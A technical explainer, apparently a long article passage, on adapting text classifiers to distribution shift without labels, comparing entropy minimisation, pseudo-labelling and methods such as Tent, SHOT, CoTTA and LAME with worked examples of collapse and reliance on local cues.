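# Test-time adaptation of text classifiers without labels, and the risk of overfitting to local cues

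## Why text classifiers fail on new text, and what adapting them without labels means

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive, neutral or negative for a review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on large amounts of raw text, then train it further on examples that people have labelled, called the source data. They then use the classifier on other text, called the target data, which has no labels and may differ from the source in subject, style, the mix of classes or what the labels mean. These differences are called distribution shift, and they usually make the classifier less accurate. Test-time adaptation aims to recover some of that accuracy by continually updating the classifier on the unlabelled target text during use, with the classifier's own predictions as the training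 signal and without access to the source data.

### How much accuracy a sentiment classifier loses

In *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, Song, Ojo and Curry (2026) tested classifiers trained on Amazon product reviews on three other datasets: SST-5, sentences from film reviews; DynaSent, short sentences that its makers chose for their difficulty; and SemEval, a set of tweets. The classifiers were based on three language models, which in increasing order of size are BERT (small by present standards), T5 and Llama-2.

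| Test set | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 | Always the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (source) | 90.38% | 90.11% | 97.15% | 84.5% |
| SST-5 | 68.47% | 76.12% | 74.16% | 37.3% |
| DynaSent | 42.71% | 47.73% | 42.73% | 33.3% |
| SemEval | 44.97% | 50.07% | 39.21% | 50.1% |

BERT loses 22 points on the film sentences, 48 on DynaSent and 45 on the tweets. Using a larger model does not prevent such losses, as Llama-2 has the best score of the three models on Amazon but the worst on the tweets.

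The last column is not from Song and colleagues. It is the score of a program that ignores the text and gives the same answer every time, and it follows from the class counts in the paper by O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, whose trained BERT classifiers Song and colleagues reused. (The headings for neutral and positive in those counts seem to have changed places. The tweet counts agree with the ones that Nakov, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2016 Task 4*, gave for the same test set only after a swap, and even then they differ by a handful of tweets.)

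Positive reviews make up 84.5% of the Amazon test set, so BERT's 90.38% accuracy is only six points better than labelling every review positive. DynaSent has equal numbers of each class, and there BERT beats giving every example the same label by nine points. By this measure BERT does better on DynaSent than on Amazon. It would be absurd to judge the classifier this way, but the comparison shows that raw accuracy can mislead. On the tweets, BERT does worse than labelling every tweet neutral.

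All four test sets use the labels positive, neutral and negative, but these don't mean exactly the same thing in each set because people assigned them differently. The Amazon labels are star ratings. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled these datasets into a benchmark called BOSS in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They kept reviews with one, three or five stars and dropped those with two or four. They treated SST-5 the same way, dividing its scores into five bins and dropping the second and fourth, so it has three classes here despite its name. For the tweets, Nakov and colleagues had annotators rate each one on a five-point scale, then merged the two positive grades and the two negative ones. Mildly positive tweets therefore stay in the test set, and a classifier that has never seen a four-star review has to classify them. For 7,928 of the 20,632 test tweets, no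 three of the five annotators agreed, and the label is a rounded average.

DynaSent differs even more. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) reserved "neutral" for sentences that convey no sentiment and gave annotators a separate category for mixed feelings, which three-star reviews often express. They also designed the test set so that the best models they could train would perform at chance. They collected sentences that a strong classifier seemed to get wrong, then had crowdworkers write new ones to fool its successor. Some of the 48-point gap is therefore due to deliberate difficulty.

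Yuan and colleagues also chose hard cases. Among candidate datasets whose content differed enough from Amazon's, they preferred those on which a T5 classifier trained on Amazon lost the most accuracy. That classifier scored 89.25% on Yelp reviews, 92.69% on IMDb film reviews and 95.63% on another set of product reviews. The last two are easier because they have no neutral class, but the IMDb figure still suggests that moving from products to films is not enough to make a sentiment classifier fail.

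The SST-5 gap is the cleanest of the three, since the same rule produced its classes, but changed text explains only part of it. Neutral examples make up about 10% of the Amazon test set and 36% of SST-5, and they are generally hard to classify. A classifier that Potts and colleagues trained on several review datasets reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 89 on positive Amazon reviews and 54 on neutral ones. A larger share of neutral examples would therefore lower accuracy even if the style of the text stayed the same. Song and colleagues attribute much of the loss to reliance on style, such as syntax and register. They may well be right, but accuracy figures alone cannot separate that effect from the effect of having more neutral examples.

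### Three ways in which text can shift

Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, give the standard definitions of distribution shift. The joint distribution of a text $x$ and its label $y$ can be factored in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$, and shifts can differ in which of these factors changes.

The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, can change while the relation of text to label, $p(y|x)$, stays the same, which is usually called covariate shift. O'Brien and colleagues made a nearly pure example by having a language model restyle 7,600 news items as social media posts, each keeping the topic label of its original. Although the change of style was thorough, the accuracy of their BERT classifier, with some help from rewritten inputs, fell only about four points, from about 93.5% on the original items to just under 90% on the posts. The task was topic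 classification, not sentiment, and they did not check every post by hand.

In label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change while the distribution of texts within each class, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. The Amazon data already has label shift between its training and test sets. Yuan and colleagues sampled 10,000 training reviews from each of the three classes but did not rebalance the test set. As a result, a third of the training reviews are positive, compared with more than five in six of the test reviews.

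The relation between text and label, $p(y|x)$, can also change, so that the same words should get a different label. Xiao and Snoek call this concept shift and mention different annotation methods as one cause. For example, four of the five annotators marked the DynaSent sentence "Probably a little pricey for lunch." as negative, but it would count as neutral if it were the text of a three-star review.

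Unlabelled text is enough to detect changed inputs, because one can compare the words, lengths and internal representations of the new text with those of the old. Class proportions are harder to estimate. Suppose a two-class classifier recognises 90% of positive texts and wrongly labels 20% of negative ones positive. If it labels 55% of the target texts positive, and $\pi$ is the true share of positives, then $0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.55$, and $\pi$ is one half. This calculation is sound only if the 90% and 20% rates are the same on the target texts as on the source texts, and changed inputs are likely to change them.

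A change in the relation between text and labels cannot be detected from the text alone. Suppose the same sentences were labeled twice, once by DynaSent's annotators and once from star ratings. Without the labels, the two datasets would be identical. Any method that uses only the text and the source model would therefore make the same predictions for both, and wherever the labels differ, at least one prediction would be wrong. Xiao and Snoek note that most methods assume covariate shift, but the sentiment benchmarks above contain all three kinds of shift at once.

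### Adapting while the text arrives

Test-time adaptation runs as a loop. A batch of unlabelled texts arrives, say 32 tweets. The classifier predicts their labels, and those predictions go out to whoever wanted them. Then it computes a loss on the same tweets, one that needs no labels, and changes its weights a little to reduce it. The next batch meets the changed weights. In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t),$$

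where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights when batch $x_t$ arrives, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Some methods update first and predict the same batch afterwards, which is how Xiao and Snoek write it. Either way nobody goes back to correct earlier answers, and unless the method resets the weights, the hundredth batch depends on all the updates made on the ninety-nine before it. The yardstick is the no-adaptation baseline: the accuracy of the source model, left unchanged, on the same texts.

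Several older set-ups are similar but easier. In domain adaptation, the developer trains on labelled source data and a sample of the target data before deployment. Source-free domain adaptation doesn't use the source data, but it processes the entire target set, often many times, before making any predictions. In both cases, the developer can stop, inspect the result and discard it. A classifier that adapts in use has only a small batch to work with and must keep making predictions.

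Test-time augmentation is also abbreviated TTA, and Song and colleagues distinguish it from test-time adaptation. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system makes several altered versions of one input, classifies each, and combines the predictions by averaging or voting. O'Brien and colleagues, and later Song and colleagues, use a large language model to write four such versions. A bad rewrite can spoil the prediction for that text but doesn't affect the next one, whereas a bad update stays in the weights. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, similarly distinguish methods that change a model's state from methods that use extra computation without leaving a lasting change. They class test-time adaptation as the group of state-changing methods that deals mainly with distribution shift.

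### Confidence, entropy and pseudo-labels

Without labels, the loss has to come from the predictions themselves. A classifier first produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

People read these numbers as probabilities. Confidence is the largest of them. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out the whole set is, in units called nats.

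A classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative might give one review probabilities of (0.9, 0.1). The entropy is then 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. If it gives another review (0.6, 0.4), the entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. With three classes the maximum is 1.099, so an entropy that indicates near-total doubt in a two-class task can indicate only moderate doubt in a three-class task.

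A pseudo-label is the classifier's own top answer, treated as if it were correct. Both reviews get the pseudo-label "positive", so the difference between a confident prediction and an uncertain one is lost unless a selection rule takes it into account. Entropy minimisation adjusts the weights to make the predicted probabilities less even, without using an explicit pseudo-label. For a single two-class prediction, this usually raises the probability of the class that is already more likely.

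Neither quantity involves the true label. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325 whether the review is glowing or sarcastic. Entropy is still used because, empirically, confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this when they rewrote only the inputs with high entropy. They set the threshold on source data alone, cut the number of rewritten inputs by 57.74% on average with BERT, and still improved accuracy on the target sets. So entropy seems to remain somewhat informative about correctness under shift. But their classifier stayed frozen, and a roughly right threshold is enough for choosing which texts to rewrite, whereas training on the predictions requires them to be more reliable.

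### Local cues, and a model that learns from itself

A classifier can make a confident prediction from very little evidence. Nakov and colleagues found that the tweets they had collected were overwhelmingly neutral. To reduce the imbalance, they kept only tweets containing at least one word that a published list scores above 0.3 for positive or negative sentiment in at least one of its senses. The remaining neutral tweets therefore all contain such a word, though they may use it in a different sense. If that word is common in five-star reviews, a classifier trained on reviews may well label the tweet positive with high confidence.

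Such a cue is local in the text. It is a word, phrase or punctuation habit that goes with a label in the source data, even though the rest of the sentence determines the correct label. A cue can also be local in time. The SemEval test set covers 100 topics with about 200 tweets each. Suppose the tweets arrive topic by topic, and one topic is a football club whose fans are unhappy about a weekend without a match. Nakov and colleagues gave their annotators an example of such a tweet, which is negative overall but highly positive about Leeds United. The club's name would go with the label "negative" for about 200 tweets, and then the topic would change. Shuffling the target data would remove that pattern but leave the misleading sentiment words in place. In this example the cue is local in both senses, because the temporary pattern depends on a single name.

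Adaptation has to work with predictions that may rest on either kind of cue. Suppose the classifier calls a neutral tweet positive because it contains the word "great". The update makes that prediction more confident, possibly by giving "great" more weight, which makes the same mistake more likely on the next tweet. The same kind of update can also help. If a tweet uses "great" sincerely and also contains slang that never occurs in Amazon reviews, the update can tie the slang to the positive class, so the classifier learns something true about tweets without a label. Entropy falls in both cases, and nothing in the unlabelled batch distinguishes them, because the model learns from its own predictions, which may already depend on the wrong cue.

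## How a classifier is updated from its own predictions

Designing an adaptation method means choosing a loss, which incoming texts count towards it, and which weights can change and by how much. The best-known combinations of these choices date from 2020 to 2023, and nearly all began as methods for images. They remain the reference points. In their 2026 survey of the field, Niu, Chen and colleagues still present Tent as the foundational example of adapting an off-the-shelf model.

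### Tent

Tent, short for "test entropy", uses a single loss, the average entropy of the predictions on a batch. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed it for image networks with batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer standardises each feature over all the images in a batch and then rescales it:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\bar{x} + \beta.$$

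In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation stored from source training, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. Tent changes all four, in two different ways:

1. Each normalisation layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch, in place of the stored values.
2. The network makes its predictions, which go out as the answers.
3. The optimiser computes the gradient of the average entropy with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and moves them one step downhill. All other weights, more than 99% of the network, stay as they were.

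Tent assumes that confident predictions are mostly right, so that lower entropy brings lower error. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions were right more often on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. But the change in entropy after adaptation correlated only weakly with the change in the true loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Tent also made results worse on one hard shift, where a network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% after. It brought no improvement on two image sets made by repeating the original data collection, where the shift was natural. New kinds of text probably resemble those two sets more than they resemble blurred photographs.

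### Pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labelling keeps the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, and puts the pseudo-label $\hat{y}$ where the true label would go:

$$L = -\ln p_{\hat{y}}.$$

The loss does not determine which weights are updated. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues used pseudo-labelling as a baseline for images and trained only on predictions above a confidence threshold. Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, applied both Tent and pseudo-labelling to a text model, the multilingual Transformer XLM-R, and used no threshold for pseudo-labelling. The model had to find the answer to a question in a passage by choosing a start position and an end position. They treated each choice as a separate classification and averaged the two losses. For each batch, they took one gradient step on all the weights, with dropout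 (the random switching-off of units during training) turned off when the model produced its predictions.

Training on the classifier's top answer assumes that this answer is right often enough for the training to do more good than harm, which is a cruder assumption than Tent's. Ye and colleagues point out that nothing verifies the labels, and that a model may never recover once it starts to deteriorate.

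### SHOT

If lowering entropy can push everything towards one class, an obvious remedy is to ask for variety as well. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, did this in SHOT, a method for recognising objects in images. Its main loss has two terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) \;-\; H(\bar{p}), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

The loss is Tent's loss minus the entropy of the average prediction, $\bar{p}$. It falls when each prediction is confident but the predictions together cover the classes evenly.

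SHOT freezes the network's last layer, which turns features into class scores, and trains the encoder beneath it. Liang and colleagues reasoned that the last layer preserves information about the source classes, so the encoder should learn to map target data to features like those the layer was trained on. This works only if the frozen layer's class boundaries are still right for the target data.

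Even so, a classifier can become more confident in the wrong class. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes, with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the entropy may push the prediction to complete certainty about the first class. They therefore added pseudo-labels based on feature vectors. For each class, they averaged the feature vectors of all target samples, weighted by the predicted probability of that class, and gave every sample the label of the nearest average. They recomputed the averages from these labels, relabelled the samples once more, and added a cross-entropy loss on the result. The label of a sample near a class boundary thus depends on which other target samples it resembles.

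The original SHOT does source-free domain adaptation, so it can use the whole target set. A version that runs on a stream of text has to estimate $\bar{p}$ and the class averages from one batch or a few recent ones. A batch of 32 tweets gives a rough estimate of three class proportions and a poor estimate of three average feature vectors.

### One batch under three losses

Suppose a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, receives a batch of four product reviews. It gives "Loved it" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "Good value" 0.80, "Does the job" 0.60 and "Broke in a week" 0.30. With two classes, these probabilities depend only on the difference between the positive and negative scores. This difference is the log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of positive.

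Differentiating each loss shows which way and how strongly gradient descent pushes $z$, up to a common factor. For Tent, the push is $p(1-p)z$. For pseudo-labelling, it is $1-p$ when the pseudo-label is positive and $-p$ when it is negative. For SHOT's two-term loss, without the extra pseudo-labels, it is $p(1-p)(z-\bar{z})$, where $\bar{z}$ is the log-odds of the batch's average probability. Here the average is 0.66 and $\bar{z}$ is 0.67.

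| Review | Probability of positive | Tent | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loved it" | 0.95 | +0.14 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| "Good value" | 0.80 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| "Does the job" | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.06 |
| "Broke in a week" | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.32 |

Tent pushes every prediction away from 0.5. The push is strongest at a probability of about 0.82 and fades to nothing at 0.5 and at 1. Pseudo-labelling pushes predictions in the same directions, but hardest where the classifier is least sure, so it pushes "Does the job" four times as hard as Tent does. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would exclude that review, but it would also exclude "Broke in a week", leaving the classifier to train on two reviews, both labelled positive.

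SHOT pushes each prediction away from the batch average instead of away from one half. The prediction for "Does the job" is slightly positive but less positive than the batch average, so SHOT pushes that prediction towards negative.

Each method changes weights that all the reviews share, so it can't adjust one score at a time. As a crude simplification, suppose the only adjustable weight is a number $b$ added to every review's log-odds. The pushes in each column then add up. Under Tent the sum is positive, because the three reviews classified as positive outweigh the one classified as negative, and $b$ rises. Once $b$ passes 0.85, "Broke in a week" is also classified as positive, and all four reviews push $b$ up. Entropy then falls towards zero as the classifier collapses to calling every review positive.

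Pseudo-labelling also raises $b$, but only to about 0.56, where the average probability of positive equals the share of positive pseudo-labels, three in four, and the reviews' contributions to the update cancel. The classifier still labels "Broke in a week" negative, but with less confidence. SHOT lowers $b$ to about −1.1 and stops there, with two reviews classified as positive and two as negative.

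The batch term in SHOT's loss discourages collapse. If all four reviews become certainly positive, Tent's loss drops from 0.50 to its minimum of zero, whereas SHOT's rises from −0.14 to zero. SHOT's loss is −0.56 when three reviews are certainly positive and one is certainly negative, and −0.69 for an even split. The loss is therefore lowest for an even split, even if three of the reviews, surely including "Does the job", are really positive. On the Amazon test set, where more than five in six reviews are positive, the same term would push predictions away from the true label proportions in most batches.

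Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues argued that Tent avoids the trivial solution of complete certainty because it optimises shared weights over a whole batch. Sharing weights prevents Tent from making each prediction certain independently, but the model can still become certain by assigning every input to the same class. Niu, Chen and colleagues list such collapse, under severe shifts or shifts in the class proportions, as a weakness of entropy-based methods. They recommend these methods for modest changes in the inputs, with a source model whose confidence is reasonably accurate.

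### Which weights to change in a Transformer

Most text classifiers, including BERT and T5, are Transformers, which have no batch normalisation. Many use layer normalisation instead, which standardises the features of each token (a word or piece of a word) using only that token's own features. The formula has the same form, with its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the mean and standard deviation are computed afresh for each token, on source and target text alike. The half of Tent that replaces stored source statistics therefore does not apply, because none are stored.

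For some image shifts, most of the improvement came from recomputing the normalisation statistics, which uses no loss and no gradient. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest level of damage, the unadapted network of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues misclassified 40.8% of the images. Recomputing the statistics reduced this to 17.3%, and minimising entropy reduced it to 14.3%. So 23.5 of the 26.5 points were gained without learning from predictions. Entropy minimisation contributed more than the new statistics when they moved a network from house numbers to handwritten digits. There, the new statistics cut the error from 18.2% to 15.7%, and entropy minimisation cut it further to 10.0%. Still, large gains on damaged images are a poor guide to how much entropy minimisation alone can improve text classification.

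Attention, the operation that defines a Transformer, does not prevent adaptation. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues also adapted image networks that combined self-attention with batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100-C, the error of one such network fell from 55.3% to 39.7% with new normalisation statistics, and to 36.7% with Tent.

There are roughly three options for which weights to train in a text classifier. The closest to Tent is to train only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the layer-normalisation layers, which are about 38,000 of the 110 million weights in the base version of BERT. Training them can strengthen or weaken existing features but can't easily build new ones, so this option suits a shift in the data that changes how strongly the useful features respond but leaves them intact.

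The next option is to add adapters, which are small trainable modules, to a frozen model. A common kind, the low-rank adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 12,288 new weights instead of the original 589,824. If one of the thin matrices starts at zero, the adapted model initially makes the same predictions as the source model. Deleting the adapter restores the source model. This method assumes that low-rank corrections to the chosen weight matrices are enough to adapt the model.

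Training all the weights allows the largest corrections and the largest mistakes. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues reported that it never beat the unadapted network. Their own results on another shift, from computer renderings to real photographs of objects, point the other way: training every layer except the last cut the error from 45.6% to 39.6%. And in question answering, Ye and colleagues changed every weight of XLM-R and still raised its average score with pseudo-labelling. The size of the step matters as much as the number of weights. In one analysis, Ye and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.000005, while Tent's rate on ImageNet was 0.00025, at least fifty times as large. (The optimisers may differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

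Updating only a few weights still takes a lot of computation and memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the network. Niu, Chen and colleagues cite 5,165 megabytes of memory for Tent on an image Transformer, compared with 832 for prediction alone. They advise using the smallest set of weights that can capture the expected shift, and avoiding large, lasting updates when the feedback is poor or there is no way to undo them.

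### Keeping the weights near the source

A designer who trains many weights over a long stream needs some way to limit how much those weights change. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) combines two such limits in CoTTA, a method for images whose conditions keep changing, as when a car drives from sunshine into rain.

One is a teacher. CoTTA starts with two copies of the source model, and only the copy called the student learns by gradient descent. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities $q$ and its own probabilities $p$:

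$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k.$$

After each step the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move a little towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta.$$

The final answers come from the teacher, which is an average over many past models, rather than from the student, which is the latest one. Wang, Fink and colleagues assume that the average predicts better, an idea they took from earlier work on training with few labels.

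The value of $\alpha$ sets how quickly the student's weights replace the source weights in the teacher. At 0.99, the source weights still make up half of the teacher after 69 steps, or about 2,200 tweets in batches of 32. At 0.999, reaching that point takes 693 steps, more than the whole SemEval test set provides. If the tweets arrive topic by topic, each topic fills about six batches, and at 0.99 the student's weights from those batches make up about 6% of the teacher. A cue that holds for only one topic therefore has little effect on the teacher at first, but its effect can grow if it persists in the student.

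Unlike entropy minimisation, this loss can lower the student's confidence. The gradient with respect to the student's score for class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.90, the update lowers the student's probability. The student and teacher start as identical copies, so the gradient is initially zero if the input is unaltered and dropout is off.

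In CoTTA, altered copies of the input produce the student's first update. When the source model's confidence falls below a threshold, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several random alterations of the image and uses the average as the target. Text would need rewrites like those of O'Brien and colleagues, and a rewrite that changed the sentiment would give the student a wrong target. OIL, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs no alterations because it trains the student on the teacher's top answer instead of its probabilities.

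CoTTA's other device, stochastic restoration, acts on the student. After every update it resets a few randomly chosen weights to their source values:

$$\theta \leftarrow m\,\theta_0 + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the source value of a single weight, and $m$ is either 1 or 0, redrawn for each weight at each step. According to *CRoP* (2024), a paper on personalising models for sensor data that used CoTTA as a baseline, the probability of a reset is very low. If it were 1%, about 37% of the weights would go a hundred steps without a reset. Because the resets are random, they are as likely to erase a useful correction as a misleading one. They help if the source model is safe to return to and the remaining weights can rebuild the useful corrections that were erased.

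A gentler alternative is to charge for movement. EATA, the method of Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adds a penalty to Tent's entropy loss:

$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The factor $\omega_i$ estimates how much the source task depends on weight $i$. It is computed from a small number of unlabelled samples that resemble the source data, using the model's own pseudo-labels. The penalty therefore protects weights that supported the source predictions, including predictions that relied on a local cue.

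SAR is also a descendant of Tent. It drops samples with high entropy from the update, on the grounds that their gradients are unreliable, and it looks for flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights make little difference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes the second part as a minimax problem, which has the form

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} H(\theta + \epsilon).$$

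The optimiser computes the gradient, takes a trial step of length $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient again at that point, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. An isolated bad update should do less damage as a result. But a model that gives every text the same answer with near-certainty is also in a flat region, because small changes in the weights wouldn't alter its predictions. Flatness therefore can't prevent collapse by itself, and avoiding collapse also depends heavily on whether the filter keeps out the samples that cause it.

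The crudest safeguard is to reload the source model from time to time. Niu, Chen and colleagues distinguish episodic methods, which do this at set boundaries, from continual ones, which carry the changes forward. The boundary can be a single input, a fixed number of batches or the arrival of a new kind of data. Frequent resets stop errors from spreading but also discard what the model has learnt. If a method predicts first and updates afterwards, as Tent does, a reset after every batch would undo each weight update before it could affect a prediction. Methods that reset after every input therefore update before they predict. Resetting when the data changes is the most attractive choice in theory, but in practice somebody has to notice the change. With SemEval tweets in topic order, a reset every 200 tweets would match the topic boundaries almost by luck, while a reset every 1,000 would let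 updates made on negative tweets about a football club affect predictions on the next four topics.

### Correcting predictions and leaving the weights alone

LAME leaves the weights as they are. It takes the frozen classifier's probabilities for a batch and adjusts them so that texts with similar internal features get similar answers. If $q_{ik}$ is the original probability of class $k$ for text $i$, and $w_{ij}$ measures how similar texts $i$ and $j$ are, LAME repeats the update

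$$r_{ik} \leftarrow \frac{q_{ik}\,\exp\!\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_{jk}\big)}{\sum_c q_{ic}\,\exp\!\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_{jc}\big)}$$

until the corrected probabilities $r$ settle. It starts from $r = q$ and needs no gradient.

Suppose "Does the job" has a 0.60 probability of being positive and one close neighbour in the batch, with a similarity of 1. One round of updating raises the probability to 0.73 if the neighbour is "Good value" and lowers it to 0.50 if the neighbour is "Broke in a week".

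LAME relies on the assumption that texts with similar features share a label. Like the others, this assumption can fail because the features come from the source model. Two tweets may have similar features only because both contain "great". LAME would then make their shared mistake more consistent within the batch. It leaves the classifier unchanged for the next batch, so it can't learn from a hundred batches that a piece of slang is positive.

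### Loss, samples and movement

Set side by side, the methods differ in more than one respect at a time.

| Method | Loss | Samples used | What changes, and what holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Entropy | All | Normalisation weights and statistics |
| Pseudo-labelling | Cross-entropy with own top answer | All, or those above a threshold | Left to the designer |
| SHOT | Entropy, variety over the batch, labels from class averages | All | Encoder; last layer frozen |
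| EATA | Entropy | Confident and not redundant | Normalisation weights; penalty on movement |
| CoTTA | Cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities | All | All weights; slow teacher and random resets |
| SAR | Entropy at the worst nearby weights | Confident | Normalisation weights; search for flat regions |
| LAME | Agreement between similar texts | All | Predictions only |

If CoTTA beats Tent on some stream, the cause could be CoTTA's loss, its larger set of trainable weights, its teacher or its resets. A developer might credit the teacher and add one to a text classifier while training only the layer-normalisation weights, but the comparison did not test that combination. SAR and EATA are closer to Tent, but each still combines a filter with a restraint on the update.

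Filtering the samples can also change how far the weights move. If a filter keeps 16 of 32 tweets and the program divides the sum of their losses by 32, the update will usually be smaller than without the filter. If it divides by 16, the update stays roughly the same size but is based on half as many tweets. When the filter rejects a whole batch, there may be no update. A filtered run can therefore end up closer to the source model than an unfiltered one, and on a stream where adaptation does harm, that alone would make the filter look good. Testing whether the choice of tweets matters requires comparing the filter with a random choice of 16, using the same loss, trainable weights and number of steps.

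## What theory predicts when a model learns from its own predictions

If a classifier is small enough, we can use algebra to work out what happens when it learns from confident, uncertain or random samples. The result depends on whether the classifier already gives more weight to the right evidence than to the wrong evidence, which may be impossible to tell from unlabelled texts.

### The push on one score

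Let $z$ be the score of a two-class linear model, the log-odds of the positive class, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating the entropy in two stages gives

$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p} = -z, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

If the score $z$ could move freely, a descent step of size $\eta$ would change it by $\eta\,z\,p(1-p)$. Tent applied this push to each of the four product reviews. The push is largest where $z(2p-1) = 1$, at a probability $p$ of about 0.82, and falls to a fifth of that maximum at a probability of 0.99.

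With any number of classes, the same chain rule (set out step by step in *STAG*, 2024) gives a push of $p_k(\ln p_k + H)$ on the score of class $k$. Suppose a tweet gets 0.45 for neutral, 0.40 for positive and 0.15 for negative. The pushes are +0.10, +0.04 and −0.13, so the update mainly lowers the score for negative and slightly favours neutral over positive. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026), a study of models that match images with text, proves that the top class always gets the largest push. An entropy step on one text alone therefore can't change the predicted class. Any correction has to come from updates on other texts, which change the same weights.

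The formula also bears on a dispute about why confidence filters work. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, drops high-entropy samples on the assumption that they tend to have large gradients. For a two-class score, this assumption fails at the extreme, because the most uncertain text has a gradient of zero. But the gradient on the weights also depends on the features, and a high-entropy prediction over a thousand classes can be far from uniform, so the link between entropy and gradient size may still hold in some image networks.

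*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a paper on medical images, calls the gradient argument false and proposes a different mechanism. When two clusters of samples merge, the region around the decision boundary fills with samples that have crossed to the wrong side. These samples have high entropy, so an entropy filter removes a disproportionate share of them. This account is more convincing, but it depends on most of the uncertain samples being misclassified.

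### A stable word and a local cue

Here is an invented example, with numbers that come from no paper or dataset. Every text contains a stable word $s$, which always matches the label, and a local cue $c$, which matches it in a fraction $q$ of target texts. The word, the cue and the label each take the value +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. The classifier computes

$$z = w_s s + w_c c.$$

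Source training has left it with a weight of 1.0 on the word and 1.5 on the cue, and $q$ is 0.3.

In 30% of the texts, the word and the cue agree, so the score has a magnitude of 2.5 and the classifier is right with 92% confidence. In the other 70%, they conflict, the cue outweighs the word, and the classifier is wrong with 62% confidence. Baseline accuracy, without adaptation, is therefore 30%. Every correct prediction is more confident than every wrong one, which should be ideal for a model learning from its own predictions.

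One descent step changes each weight by the average of $z\,p(1-p)$ times the feature. An agreeing text adds 0.175 to both weights. A conflicting text subtracts 0.118 from the weight on the word and adds 0.118 to the weight on the cue. Per unit of learning rate, the full batch gives

$$\Delta w_s = 0.3 \times 0.175 - 0.7 \times 0.118 \approx -0.030,$$
$$\Delta w_c = 0.3 \times 0.175 + 0.7 \times 0.118 \approx +0.135.$$

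The table compares the selection rules, averaging over the selected texts, and repeats the calculation with the starting weights swapped.

| Texts used | Start: word 1.0, cue 1.5 | Start: word 1.5, cue 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | word −0.030, cue +0.135 | word +0.135, cue −0.030 |
| Confident only (above 0.8) | word +0.175, cue +0.175 | word +0.175, cue +0.175 |
| Uncertain only | word −0.118, cue +0.118 | word +0.118, cue −0.118 |
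| Random subset | As for all, on average | As for all, on average |

With the original weights, the confidence filter selects only texts that the classifier gets right, but training on them corrects no errors. Both weights rise equally, so the cue's weight stays 0.5 larger and every conflicting text is still misclassified with the same score. Texts where the features agree contain no information about which feature to trust. Entropy falls on these texts because the scores grow, a shortcut that *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes in entropy minimisation.

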